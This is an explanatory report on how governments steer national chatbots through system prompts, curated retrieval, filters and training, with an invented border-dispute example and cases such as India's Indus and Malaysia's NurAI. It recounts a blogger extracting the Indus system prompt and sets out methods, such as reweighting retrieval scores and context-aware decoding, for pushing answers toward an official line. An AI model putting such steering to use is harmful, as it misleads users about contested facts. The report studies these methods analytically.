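# System prompts, filters and weight changes as ways to enforce national values in chatbots

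## The parts of a national chatbot and where values can be placed

A national chatbot is a conversational AI system that a state runs, funds or sponsors, or that must follow a state's rules about content. Governments want one for several reasons. Global products often work poorly in smaller languages, and some officials do not want citizens' data to leave the country. A state may also want the chatbot's answers to match its laws, its dominant religion or its official account of a war or a border. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, warns that a state relying on someone else's model may give up control over how people hear about history and national identity.

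A state, or a company acting for it, can get the answers the state wants in two broad ways. It can leave an existing model unchanged and surround it with instructions, approved documents and filters, or it can train the model until the model's own answers change. Real systems mix the two, and outsiders often cannot tell how. Researchers have observed some of these methods at work and operators have disclosed others, but quite often people only infer them from the answers. Most of the close studies are of Chinese services. The public record is thinner for India, Southeast Asia, the Gulf, Russia and Europe.

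### What the parts are

The core of a national chatbot is a large language model, a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the software draws one according to those probabilities, repeating the process until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that developers set by training. Most of that training is pretraining, in which developers run the model over a huge body of text and keep adjusting the weights to improve its predictions of the next token. Post-training then uses example conversations, ratings of answers and tests with checkable results to turn the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines certain requests. It needs far less material than pretraining. For Microsoft's Phi-4 model, Lu and colleagues list about 10 trillion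 tokens of pretraining and 8 billion tokens of worked examples. Parametric knowledge is the information a model can provide from its weights alone, without a supplied document.

The base model of a national chatbot is the existing model, often a foreign one, that its makers started from. Engineers also use the term more narrowly, for a model that has had no post-training. Some base models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify the weights. Others are available only as a hosted service, where people send text to the operator's app or programming interface and get text back, but never hold the weights. A government that adopts a hosted service usually has to ask the owner for any change to the model itself.

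The wrapper is everything around an unchanged model. The system prompt is text, normally hidden from users, that the operator puts before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. In retrieval grounding, software fetches documents, here from approved sources, for the model to answer from. An input filter can stop a question before the model processes it, and an output filter can stop an answer before or while it appears. Some filters are lists of forbidden words. Others use a guard classifier, a separate model that sorts messages into allowed and forbidden categories. Further training and direct editing of the weights are weight-level changes and fall outside the wrapper.

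### One question, from the keyboard to the screen

Velmark and Tasnia are two invented countries that both claim the Orren Valley. Tasnia administers it, most foreign maps mark it as disputed, and Velmark's schoolbooks teach that it has always belonged to Velmark. Velmark's government sponsors a chatbot, and a student asks it who owns the valley.

Pretraining shapes part of the answer before the student types anything. If most Velmarian writing about the valley comes from state newspapers, a model pretrained on the web will tend to repeat the newspapers' line when asked in Velmarian. UC San Diego describes research that found evidence of this kind of language effect. Human raters compared commercial models' answers to the same political questions in Chinese and in English. On questions about China, they judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time; on other questions,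 the rate was no different from chance. Velmark can influence pretraining without any access to the model by publishing a lot, but it cannot control the effect very precisely and has to wait until a developer next pretrains a model.

The question then reaches the input filter. Velmark can put the Tasnian name for the valley on a list of forbidden words, or have a guard classifier flag messages under a heading such as "territorial integrity". It can also set how suspicious a message must look before the filter blocks it. A blocked question never reaches the model, and the student sees a stock refusal, an answer that declines the question.

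If the question passes, the software assembles the text that the model will continue. This text includes the system prompt, where Velmark can add a line requiring the model to describe the valley as sovereign Velmarian territory. It also includes retrieved documents, which come from a collection that Velmark chooses. Suppose the collection holds the foreign ministry's position paper and a chapter of the school history book, but nothing from Tasnia. Then even a faithful summary of the documents will repeat the official position, and it may include source links that make it look better supported than it is.

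The weights also shape the answer as the model generates it. Velmark can train the model on many versions of the question paired with the approved answer, so that this answer tends to come out even without a system prompt or document. If it trains the weights lightly or not at all, positions from the base model can resurface. *Guided Intelligence*, China Media Project's report on Chinese models abroad, describes two real cases about territory. Abeja, a Japanese company with a grant from Japan's economy ministry, started from Qwen2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Alibaba. When testers used the Japanese name for the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims, the answer acknowledged Japanese occupation. When they added the Chinese name, the answer called the islands inalienable Chinese territory. NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Islamic guidance with a Chinese base model, gave different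 answers about who owned a contested area depending on the language of the question. That might be left over from the base model, but China Media Project suspects it could equally be deliberate tuning for each audience.

The draft answer then goes through the output filter, which can withhold it, cut it off or replace it. China Media Project observed something similar on the international website of Kimi, a chatbot from the Chinese company Moonshot. Some answers on Xinjiang and Taiwan began by drawing on international sources, then stopped and were replaced by a refusal message. If Velmark has already enforced its values in the earlier layers, though, there is nothing for the filter to block. The student gets a fluent answer in the approved framing, which is narrative steering.

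The same chain fits in one line of notation:

y ~ p_θ(y | s, D, x)

Here x is the question, s the system prompt, D the retrieved documents, θ (theta) the weights and y the answer. The line means that the software draws y at random according to the probabilities that a model with weights θ gives to possible answers, given s, D and x. Two filters, F_in and F_out, sit outside this expression. The student sees y only if F_in lets x through and F_out lets y through. A wrapper changes s, D, F_in and F_out but not θ. Training replaces θ with new weights θ′.

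Because y is a random draw, the same question can get different answers, which is why China Media Project asked each question three times. A person who downloads an open-weight model gets only θ. They choose s and D themselves and need not run any filters. If s and D are both empty, the expression becomes p_θ(y | x), which is parametric knowledge. A single answer in favour of Velmark could come from s, D or θ, and the student in Velmark cannot tell which from the screen.

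### Why states adapt a foreign model

Most governments that want their own model weights start by adapting someone else's model, and the clearest reason is the cost of computing. Lu and colleagues put the training of Apertus, a model with 70 billion weights that Swiss public institutions trained from scratch, at about 6 million GPU hours (a GPU is the chip that does most AI computing). Singapore's government-funded SEA-LION project got a model of the same size by training Meta's open-weight Llama further, for roughly 76,000 GPU hours, or about an eightieth as much. Such figures often cover only the final run, and earlier experiments can bring the total to between 1.2 and 4 times that. Data is also a constraint. SEA-LION's developers could use only text they had a legal right to, and could not match the volumes that the largest companies were training on. Experienced engineers are scarce too,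 and losing one lead architect can delay a frontier project by months or years. SEA-LION's team trained its first small models from scratch, partly because the licence of Meta's first LLaMA ruled out commercial use, and switched to adapting foreign models once better licences appeared. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says that only a small number of countries can develop frontier models themselves. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells the alternative, but the GPU figures support it.

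### Are state chatbots thin wrappers on foreign models?

People often describe state chatbots as built on a foreign base model whose weights nobody has changed, but either part of that description can be true without the other.

Estonia is the best-documented example. Its AI Leap app for schools runs on ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's education product. According to OpenAI, the education ministry leads the rollout through the AI Leap Foundation. Thian's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* reports that the state pays half the cost and that the foundation's own team refines the system instructions as feedback comes in. So the operator has disclosed both a foreign base model and its own work on the system prompt, s. The values it places there are mostly about teaching and child safety. The app asks students questions instead of giving them answers, and the foundation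 wants a child in trouble to see the Estonian emergency number, 112, and not 911. The foundation also works with the Estonian Language Institute on the models' performance and cultural accuracy, but Thian's article does not make clear whether that work changes the weights.

Lu and colleagues describe an example of work on D in Singapore. SkillsFuture Singapore, a public training agency, pairs a purchased model with a private database to analyse 30,000 customer cases a quarter. However, this is an office tool, not a chatbot for citizens.

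Chatbots elsewhere are also commonly built on foreign models, but their developers usually change the weights. SEA-LION's developers describe it as a weight-level change. According to Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia’s AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models*, Indonesia's Sahabat-AI is built on SEA-LION, so it is two steps away from the original foreign model. In India, Sarvam AI developed Sarvam-M from an open-weight model by the French company Mistral. NVIDIA's *Sarvam-m Overview* reports that about a third of the training samples are in Indian languages. The overview's sample code also includes a bland system message, so anyone who deploys Sarvam-M can add a wrapper on top.

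Two other models that come up in discussions of "sovereign" AI were made by companies. Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai (2026), in *Typhoon-S*, adapted small Chinese and Thai models to Thai use in about two days on four to eight GPUs. Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, did much the same for British norms and the Welsh language, starting from an open American model and using eight GPUs. A state could copy either method, but neither model is a state chatbot.

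Some national models, such as Apertus and Malaysia's ILMU, have no foreign base. Fulcrum calls ILMU, from the conglomerate YTL and Universiti Malaya, the only Southeast Asian model of its kind, but this overlooks SEA-LION's first version. Sarvam AI says it also trained its later Sarvam-105B, the model behind its Indus chatbot, from scratch. The "wrapper" half of the description can also be wrong on its own. HTX, the technology agency of Singapore's home-affairs services, runs its Phoenix model without open internet access or retrieval, so D is empty and the Singaporean material has to be mostly in θ. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025), a wider survey, found countries both training models from scratch and adapting existing ones.

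Outsiders cannot tell where values are placed in some chatbots. One example is HUMAIN Chat in Saudi Arabia, a closed web service that runs on ALLaM-34B, a model from the state's data authority. *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* put 23 prompts through the public interface five times each and had three other AI models grade the 115 answers, which averaged 4.54 out of 5 on safety. This test measures the whole chain at once, so it cannot separate the effect of the weights θ from that of the filters. Gizmodo's *Saudi AI Firm Launches Halal Chatbot* considers it obvious that the service will restrict information for the government. That is a reasonable guess given the country's record on internet freedom, but it is unconfirmed.

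Russia's GigaChat, from the state-controlled bank Sberbank, is built into the national messenger Max. In August 2025 a pro-war blogger asked it for objective, independent media, and its list included outlets that Moscow had banned, among them Meduza (2025), which reported the episode. Whatever layers of control Sberbank had in place did not catch the question. A separate Russian assistant for government employees runs on the American open-source programs Ollama and ChromaDB, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-run outlet. Ollama runs models and ChromaDB stores documents for searching, so the assistant probably uses retrieval, but we can't tell from these programs whose model weights it uses.

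Zetrix AI (2025), the maker of NurAI, has announced a letter of intent with the Malaysian Prime Minister's Department on standards for Shariah-compliant AI. NurAI is built on DeepSeek's V3 model, but it is much less clear what Zetrix did on top of V3. In late 2025 China Media Project asked NurAI about China's human rights reputation, and its answers drew only on Chinese government narratives. About two weeks later the same question produced more balanced answers, with material from CNN and Voice of America. A new document collection, a new system prompt or another round of training could each explain the change.

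The Emirati version of ChatGPT is still a plan and appears not to have launched by early December 2026. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported that OpenAI and the conglomerate G42 were working on a fine-tuned ChatGPT for the government's own use. Because the method was post-training, it would change the model's weights rather than wrap an unchanged model. The details were still open, and the only source for a political line consistent with the monarchy's was one unnamed person describing what the UAE hoped for. In November 2026 OpenAI signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, describes permit checks, investment analysis and a five-year plan to bring OpenAI's models to Emirati government, businesses and schools.

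The table compares these cases. "Disclosed" means the developer or operator has described the layer, "observed" means outsiders saw the behaviour, and "inferred" means the layer is a guess based on other facts.

| System | State link | Base model | Layers on record | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Leap app, Estonia | Ministry leads, state pays half | ChatGPT Edu (US) | System prompt | Disclosed, in Thian |
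| ChatGPT for the Emirati government | Planned with G42 | ChatGPT (US) | Post-training; perhaps content restrictions | Press report by Albergotti; no known launch |
| NurAI, Malaysia | Letter of intent with Prime Minister's Department | DeepSeek V3 (China) | None identified above the base | Answers observed by China Media Project |
| SEA-LION v3, Singapore | Government funding | Llama (US) | Weight-level change | Disclosed, in Lu and colleagues |
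| Sahabat-AI, Indonesia | Partnership on a citizen services platform | SEA-LION (Singapore) | Weight-level change | Base described by Fulcrum; layer inferred |
| Sarvam-M, India | None shown for this model | Mistral Small 3.1 (France) | Weight-level change; optional system prompt | Disclosed, in NVIDIA |
| HUMAIN Chat, Saudi Arabia | Model from the state data authority | ALLaM-34B (Saudi Arabia) | None identified | Interface tests in *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* |
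| GigaChat, Russia | State-controlled bank; national messenger | Sberbank's own | None identified | Answers observed, in Meduza |
| ILMU, Malaysia | Public university as partner | None, trained from scratch | Pretraining on Malaysian data | Described by Fulcrum |
| Apertus, Switzerland | Public institutions and supercomputer | None, trained from scratch | Pretraining | Disclosed, in Lu and colleagues |
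| Typhoon-S, Thailand | None shown; company project | Qwen3-4B (China), ThaiLLM-8B (Thailand) | Weight-level change | Disclosed by Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai |
| Jupiter-N, UK | None shown; company project | Nemotron 3 Super (US) | Weight-level change | Disclosed by Drayson |

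## Writing national positions into the system prompt

The quickest way for a state to put its view of history into a chatbot is to write that view down and have the operator add it to the system prompt, which precedes every conversation. This requires no training, and a civil servant who has never trained a model could draft the text. Whether it works depends on how closely the model follows the system prompt.

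### How the operator's text gets its priority

The model has no separate compartment for the system prompt. Chat software joins the operator's text and the user's question into one sequence of tokens, with marker tokens to show where each part starts, and the model computes the next token from the whole sequence. When the answer ends, the model keeps no memory of it. For the user's second question the software therefore builds a longer sequence, which starts with the system prompt again and continues with the first question, the first answer and the new question. Leaving out retrieved documents, the answer at turn t is a draw

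y_t ~ p_θ(y | s, x_1, y_1, …, x_t)

where s stays the same and the rest keeps growing. Suppose Velmark's prompt has 500 tokens, each question 50 and each answer 350. The prompt then makes up about nine-tenths of the text behind the first answer and about 6% of the text behind the twentieth. That share does not measure influence, though researchers have found that instructions tend to lose force in long conversations.

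Some chat formats barely separate the operator's instructions from the user's messages. Google's *與 Gemma 對話* ("Chatting with Gemma"), a Chinese-language guide to the company's open-weight Gemma models, describes a format with markers for only two speakers, the user and the model. Google tells developers to put their instructions at the top of the first user message. In its example, a request for pirate speech comes directly before a question about the meaning of life, and the model answers in pirate speech. Many other models do have a marker reserved for the operator, but the marker alone does not make a model follow the instructions. A model that had only been pretrained would treat "never discuss the Orren Valley" as one more line of text to continue.

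Developers use post-training to teach a model to put the operator's instructions above the user's. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024), a paper from OpenAI, describes one method. In some training examples the operator's rule and the user's request were compatible, and the model learned to satisfy both. In others the user tried to override the rule, and the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the attempt. GPT-3.5 trained this way was much better at resisting attempts to override its instructions, including kinds that were missing from the training examples, but it also refused some harmless requests.

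The text of a system prompt is in s, but the model follows it because of its weights, θ. Training makes the model more likely to follow the operator's line over a conflicting one, but on some draws it won't. A state that writes instructions for a foreign developer's hosted model depends on how that developer trained the model to rank instructions, and the developer's own usually come first. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, places OpenAI's own rules above those of the businesses and institutions that build on its models. The instructions that Estonia's AI Leap Foundation refines for its school app therefore rank below OpenAI's.

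### The Indus prompt

The best-known system prompt with national positions in it comes from Indus, the chat app of India's Sarvam AI, which runs on Sarvam-105B. According to Business Today (2026), the app appeared on the Google Play store on 19 February 2026 with a waiting list and opened to users the next day.

Sarvam is a private company with close ties to the state. The Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), a government statement from the same week, lists it among 12 organisations chosen to build Indian models under the national IndiaAI Mission. The statement puts the financial and computing support for Sarvam at ₹246.72 crore (about 2.5 billion rupees) and describes the company's models as "aligned with national objectives". Outlook Business' *Sarvam Launches Indus Chat App as Interface for its AI Models* reports that Sarvam named alignment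 with Indian needs among its priorities at launch. None of this shows that an official asked for any particular instruction.

A pseudonymous blogger published the instructions within days of the launch, in a post called *Sovereignty in a System Prompt* (2026). The text seems to have come from the chatbot itself. It breaks off in a list of critical rules, at one headed "No tool leakage", perhaps because the software blocked the words that came next. No news organisation appears to have confirmed the text independently, and Sarvam does not seem to have confirmed or denied it. A model can also garble or invent a prompt when pressed for one. Still, the text is long and specific, and its sudden end looks more like a safeguard cutting off a real prompt than like an invention. This report therefore treats the system prompt layer as observed by one outsider, but not as disclosed by Sarvam.

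A section called "India Alignment" sets national pride as the default attitude. It makes Indian court rulings and Acts of Parliament the framework of record, ahead of foreign courts, international bodies and NGOs, and tells the model, "Don't undermine rulings with 'though critics disagree.'" It also tells the model not to adopt words such as "pogrom", "ethnic cleansing" or "genocide" from foreign NGOs or media as its own framing. The model is not to treat foreign governments' travel bans or sanctions as authoritative, on the grounds that they are political decisions, not judicial findings.

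These rules very closely fit the 2002 violence in the Indian state of Gujarat. That February, a train fire at Godhra killed 59 people, most of them Hindu pilgrims. By the official count, 790 Muslims and 254 Hindus died in the violence that followed. Narendra Modi, now India's prime minister, was the state's chief minister at the time. Many scholars and human rights groups call the violence a pogrom because they believe officials allowed it or helped it along. The United States refused Modi a visa in 2005. An investigation team appointed by India's Supreme Court later found no grounds to prosecute him, and the court upheld that finding in 2022. Whoever wrote the prompt may have had other cases in mind as well, but this one involves a travel ban, a court finding and the word "pogrom".

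### What four chatbots answered

The blogger asked four chatbots, including Indus, the same questions about the 2002 violence and requested one-sentence answers. The answers differed much less than a reader of the India Alignment section would expect.

One reason may be that the instructions had little to remove. The usual English name for these events is "the 2002 Gujarat riots", and a model trained on ordinary web text will probably write "riots" or "communal violence" even without a rule against "pogrom". Length matters too, because the instruction about critics applies to the second half of a sentence, or to the second paragraph, where an assistant would normally add that a finding is disputed. All chatbots tend to omit that addition in a one-sentence answer. Questions such as why Washington refused Modi a visa, or who failed to stop the mobs, would test the rules more, especially with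 room for a full answer.

The comparison also can't isolate the prompt's effect, because the four products differ in their weights and possibly their filters. Settling the matter would require keeping the weights fixed and comparing answers with and without the system prompt, p_θ(y | s, x) and p_θ(y | x), over many draws. That is possible here because Sarvam released the weights of the 105B model. Without such a test, the similar answers are weak evidence that the prompt is harmless. They are better evidence that a leaked prompt shows what its writers wanted but can badly overstate or understate what users get.

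### Why a prompt and not training

The blogger's main argument is that Sarvam trained its own model and could have trained these positions into it, but wrote them into a prompt instead. As the post's title suggests, an important part of the "sovereign" character of Indus is therefore a page of text that anyone could give to any model.

Sarvam AI certainly had the means to shape its models through training. In 2025 it published an account of how it post-trained Sarvam-M, starting with prompts selected for quality and difficulty. According to *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, published in March 2026, the company ran every stage of the newer models' training in-house, from choosing the data to reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good answers). The larger model was pretrained on 12 trillion tokens. For safety, Sarvam built a dataset of standard and India-specific risky requests,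 and wrote an internal specification of how the model should behave, modelled on the public "constitutions" of leading AI companies. It then used an automated search to find trick questions that got past the model, and trained the model on those questions paired with answers that followed its policy.

That account suggests the weights may hold national positions, though a reader of the blogger's argument might conclude otherwise. Sarvam has described its specification without giving the contents, and "India-specific risk" could cover anything from caste insults to the events of 2002. The same positions could be in both the weights and the system prompt. According to the March account, Sarvam also rewarded the model for following instructions, which would make it more likely to obey any prompt the company wrote later.

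An operator may also prefer a prompt because it can be edited in minutes and varied between products. Sarvam's smaller model, for example, powers a platform for business conversations, where a default of national pride would be of little use. It is not known whether reasons like these guided Sarvam. The company does not mention the Indus prompt in its description of the training, and it seems to have made no other public reply to the leak. In a later comment, the blogger thought the passage on training read as though Sarvam had seen the criticism.

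Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council is developing a chatbot model called TAIDE, a second state-linked case, and here the developers disclosed the prompt themselves. Taiwan Panorama (2026) reports that the council trains the model on Taiwanese texts so that its information about Taiwan is correct and complete. The published notes for its downloadable versions include a one-sentence sample system prompt, which tells the model that it is an AI assistant from Taiwan called TAIDE, that it is glad to help users from a Taiwanese standpoint, and that it answers in Traditional Chinese. The prompt only sets the point of view, while the model's knowledge of Taiwan comes from training. "A Taiwanese standpoint" is also much vaguer than the Indus rules, so how the model interprets it depends almost entirely on the weights.

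### Where the method breaks

A model can repeat anything in its token sequence, including the operator's instructions. Operators usually add a line forbidding this, but the model can fail to follow that line, as with any other instruction. An output filter that looks for the prompt's exact wording misses translations and paraphrases. Leaks of political instructions are especially awkward, because a list of words to avoid reveals which accusations worry the operator. Private companies have had the same problem. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and withdrew the instruction.

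Instructions also conflict with habits from training. Assistants are trained on many examples in which the good answer mentions that a question is disputed, and the Indus rule about critics requires the model to drop that habit for one class of topics. Models also have a strong habit of reusing the user's words. If someone asks Indus who organised the 2002 pogrom, the habit favours repeating "pogrom" and the prompt discourages it. The result can change with the phrasing, or between answers to the same question. The rule forbids the word only as the model's own framing, so a user who asks whether human rights groups call the violence a pogrom should still get a yes.

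It is also hard to write general rules for questions nobody has asked yet. The rule "Indian courts are authoritative" is ambiguous when applied to the 2002 violence in Gujarat, because Indian courts have said different things about it. In 2004 the Supreme Court wrote of "modern day Neros" who looked elsewhere while people burned, and moved one of the murder trials out of the state. In 2018 the Delhi High Court, in a case about the killing of Sikhs in 1984, listed Gujarat in 2002 among mass crimes in which the attackers targeted minorities and the police helped them. A model that follows the courts could give an answer that the people who wrote the prompt would dislike.

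The Delhi judges also pointed out that Indian criminal law has no offence of genocide. If the test for using the word is a finding by an Indian court, an Indian trial court could hardly ever make one. Read literally, the same test would stop Indus from calling the Rwandan genocide a genocide. It probably doesn't, because a capable model infers the rule's purpose, but then the policy depends on the model's inference rather than on the text.

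The consequences also depend on who is using the chatbot. Open Magazine's *Maharashtra Puts AI to Work* (2026) reported in August that about 2,500 officials in the Indian state of Maharashtra would use Indus. Sarvam AI says they will use it to research policies and precedents and to draft notes and replies. Putting Indian law first is correct when an official is looking up a precedent, but when the official is drafting a reply to a critical NGO report, a ban on mentioning that critics disagree could remove something the minister needs to know. Neither announcement makes clear whether the officials' version includes the February instructions.

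Narrow wording avoids much of this. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a passage from the system prompt of Claude Opus 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, about a dispute with a government. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models to comply with US export controls, and it restored access on 1 July. The passage gives the dates because the events happened after the model's training data ended. It tells the model to confirm the events if someone asks, to describe the controls fairly without personal opinions, and to check for newer information where it can. This wording leaves the model far less to guess than "national pride" does, although no state wrote it and Anthropic has its own interest in how people hear the story.

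However, it covers only one event. An operator who wanted the same precision for every border, riot and war in a country's history would need a prompt hundreds of pages long, and the software would have to send all of it with every question. It is easier to store the pages in a collection and fetch only those relevant to each question.

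## Answering from state-approved sources

Retrieval grounding, which fetches approved pages for each question, gives the model the content of an approved position, which a short instruction usually can't. *Right Frame, Wrong Rule* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 304 Islamic finance questions, each with a correct Islamic answer, a correct Western answer and a wrong version of each. When the user first asked for a Shariah-compliant option, the larger open-weight models picked an Islamic answer 97% of the time, but 57% to 66% of those answers were wrong. The models had learned the vocabulary of Islamic finance better than its rules. An operator whose system prompt names an authority may therefore also need to supply the authority's text.

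### From the collection to the answer

The fullest public account of the steps is for GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions on matters such as tax, benefits and visas in the British government's app. A chatbot that enforced an official history could use the same methods, though GOV.UK Chat doesn't do this. According to its help page, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), it runs on the same model as Anthropic's Claude, so the base model is foreign. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), by the Government Digital Service, which built the chatbot, describes the other steps.

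The operator first chooses the collection. GOV.UK Chat answers only from guidance on the government's website, which runs to 80,000 pages according to *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026). Software uses each page's labels to favour authoritative, current material, and it leaves out pages with personal information. This would be Velmark's most important step. Nothing outside the collection can reach the model through retrieval, and the student gets no sign that anything is missing. (A chatbot can also search the live web, in which case the state can control which sites come back, as happens in some Chinese services.)

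Software then splits the pages into passages, since whole pages would take up too much room. GOV.UK Chat splits each page by section and keeps the headings with each passage, so a paragraph about an income limit still includes the name of the benefit. Where to split a page is mostly a technical choice, but it can change the meaning. If Velmark's history book has the national claim in one paragraph and Tasnia's objection in the next, the model may get only the claim.

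To make the passages searchable, a second model, called an embedding model, turns each one into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. GOV.UK Chat uses Amazon's Titan for this. When a question arrives, the software converts it in the same way and looks for the closest passages. A common measure of closeness is

sim(x, d) = e(x)·e(d) / (‖e(x)‖ ‖e(d)‖)

where e(x) is the list for the question and e(d) the list for a passage. The value is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction.

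The operator can then adjust the ranking. The Government Digital Service reviewed every type of document on the site and weighted each type so that current and relevant pages rank higher. Velmark could use such weights for political ends. Suppose a historian's article scores 0.80 for closeness to the student's question and the foreign ministry's paper scores 0.70. If Velmark multiplies the scores of articles by 0.8 and those of ministry papers by 1.2, the scores become 0.64 and 0.84, and the ministry's paper comes first although the article fits the question better.

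Finally, the software puts the top passages into the token sequence with the question and an instruction. GOV.UK Chat is instructed to answer only from the guidance and to cite it, and it gives a partial answer when the guidance covers only part of a question. According to the government case study *GOV.UK Chat*, the team preferred retrieval to further training because the website changes often and retrieval kept the answers more accurate and relevant. Replacing the ministry's paper would likewise change the answers of Velmark's chatbot without changing its weights.

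### When the document and the model disagree

Suppose a model learned in pretraining that the Orren Valley is disputed, and the software gives it a paper that describes the valley simply as Velmarian. Early studies gave opposite results on whether a model would keep its learned answer or follow the document. In 2021 Longpre and colleagues found that models kept their learned answer about 47% of the time, but in 2024 Xie and colleagues found that models followed the document about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the difference to the quality of the documents. Longpre's team swapped a name in a real passage, so the rest still fitted the old answer. Xie's team used fluent passages written to support the new answer, which are more like a ministry's position paper.

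Jeripity Venkata then tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about who directed or wrote something, and gave the models a one-sentence document with a false answer to each. Wikipedia page views served as an estimate of how often a fact had appeared in a model's training data. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model gave the document's false answer. The last two columns come from a set of 100 questions about both famous and obscure subjects.

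| Model | Famous facts, document only | Famous facts, after the model had first answered from memory | Instruction to use only the document | Instruction to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7 | 71.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7 | 71.7 | 100 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3 | 94.5 | 100 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0 | 53.8 | 100 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0 | 43.4 | 100 | 70.8 |

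A model usually follows a document that contradicts its training if it sees the document before giving its own answer, and an instruction can make it do so almost every time. It is most likely to keep its learned answer when the fact is famous and it has already given that answer. For obscure facts, Claude gave up its own earlier answer 95% of the time. In a national chatbot, this could help or hinder the state. If the software finds the ministry's paper for the student's first question, the model adopts Velmark's position early. If the software misses it, the model may answer "disputed" from its weights and keep that answer when the paper turns up later.

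Chatbots are trained to mention when a question is disputed, a habit that the Indus rules also conflict with. This habit can affect answers about a border but not answers about who directed a film, so the percentages for a national position could be a good deal lower.

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found that even an explicit instruction to answer only from a passage does not always work. They tested GPT-5.2 and five open-weight models, keeping only questions on which a model gave the same answer under every rewording. Under that instruction, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage contradicted its knowledge in an implausible way than when the passage agreed with it. The scores in the table were perfect, and the most likely reason for the difference is that Jeripity Venkata's models only had to repeat a name, whereas Sun's team often required some inference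 or rewording. When models only had to copy a sentence from the passage, conflict made almost no difference in Sun's experiment either. Velmark should expect its chatbot to follow approved sources more reliably on "who owns the valley?" than on "why do maps differ?"

Plausibility mattered most in the opposite task, where the models had to ignore the passage and answer from their own knowledge. GPT-5.2 got 89.2% right when the passage agreed with what it had learned, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. A plausible official account is therefore harder for a model to ignore than an implausible one.

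An operator can also instruct the model to use the supplied documents but override them where they contradict established facts. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,250 questions with deliberately corrupted passages. The model answered 63.0% correctly with ordinary retrieval and 73.5% with an instruction of this kind. In a harsher test, where the passages contained popular misconceptions, ordinary retrieval scored only 15.0%. A health ministry worried about errors in its own leaflets would want the override, but a state whose leaflets contradict established facts on purpose would leave it out.

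Approved documents can also disagree with each other, for instance if Velmark keeps a few Tasnian papers in the collection for appearances. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of contradictory tables about invented people and organisations, and attributed each table to an invented source. Eleven of the models favoured both government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users, and government ranked first overall. When the social media user's table appeared twice, all the models switched to that version, although the copy added no evidence. When a single table instead named two users as its source, the models stayed with the government. Telling the models to ignore repetition only partly removed the effect of the extra copy.

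A ministry's letterhead would thus make a chatbot more likely to accept Velmark's position, and ten near-identical press releases would probably have a larger effect. The experiment used English text, multiple-choice answers and agencies with no reputation, so it can't show how a model treats a real ministry that its training data describes as unreliable.

### Context-aware decoding

In 2023 models ignored documents more often, and Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed a remedy that needs no training. Before choosing a token, a model gives every candidate a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Context-aware decoding runs the model twice, with and without the document, and draws the next token from

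softmax[(1+α)·logit(y | D, x) − α·logit(y | x)]

The number α sets how strongly to amplify whatever the document changed. At α = 0 this is ordinary generation.

Take the student's question and suppose there are only two possible answers, "Velmark" and "disputed". All the scores here are invented.

| | Score for "Velmark" | Score for "disputed" | Probability of "Velmark" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the document | 1.0 | 3.0 | 12% |
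| With the document | 2.0 | 2.5 | 38% |
| Context-aware, α = 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 56% |
| Context-aware, α = 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 73% |

At α = 1, the score for "Velmark" is 2 × 2.0 − 1.0 = 3.0 and the score for "disputed" is 2 × 2.5 − 3.0 = 2.0. The document shifted the model's scores towards "Velmark" but left "disputed" ahead, and the method doubled that shift. In this example, "Velmark" takes the lead once α exceeds one third.

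Shi and colleagues tested their method on passages in which other researchers had replaced the right answer with a random name. Meta's LLaMA-30B gave that name 9.6% of the time with ordinary generation and 37.7% of the time with the method at α = 1.

The method amplifies mistakes in the same way. Suppose an approved encyclopedia misprints the year of Velmark's independence. The model's weights alone give the right year a 4-point lead, or a probability of 98%. The misprint cuts the lead to 1 point and the probability to 73%. With α = 1, the lead becomes 2 × 1 − 4 = −2, and the probability of the right year drops to 12%.

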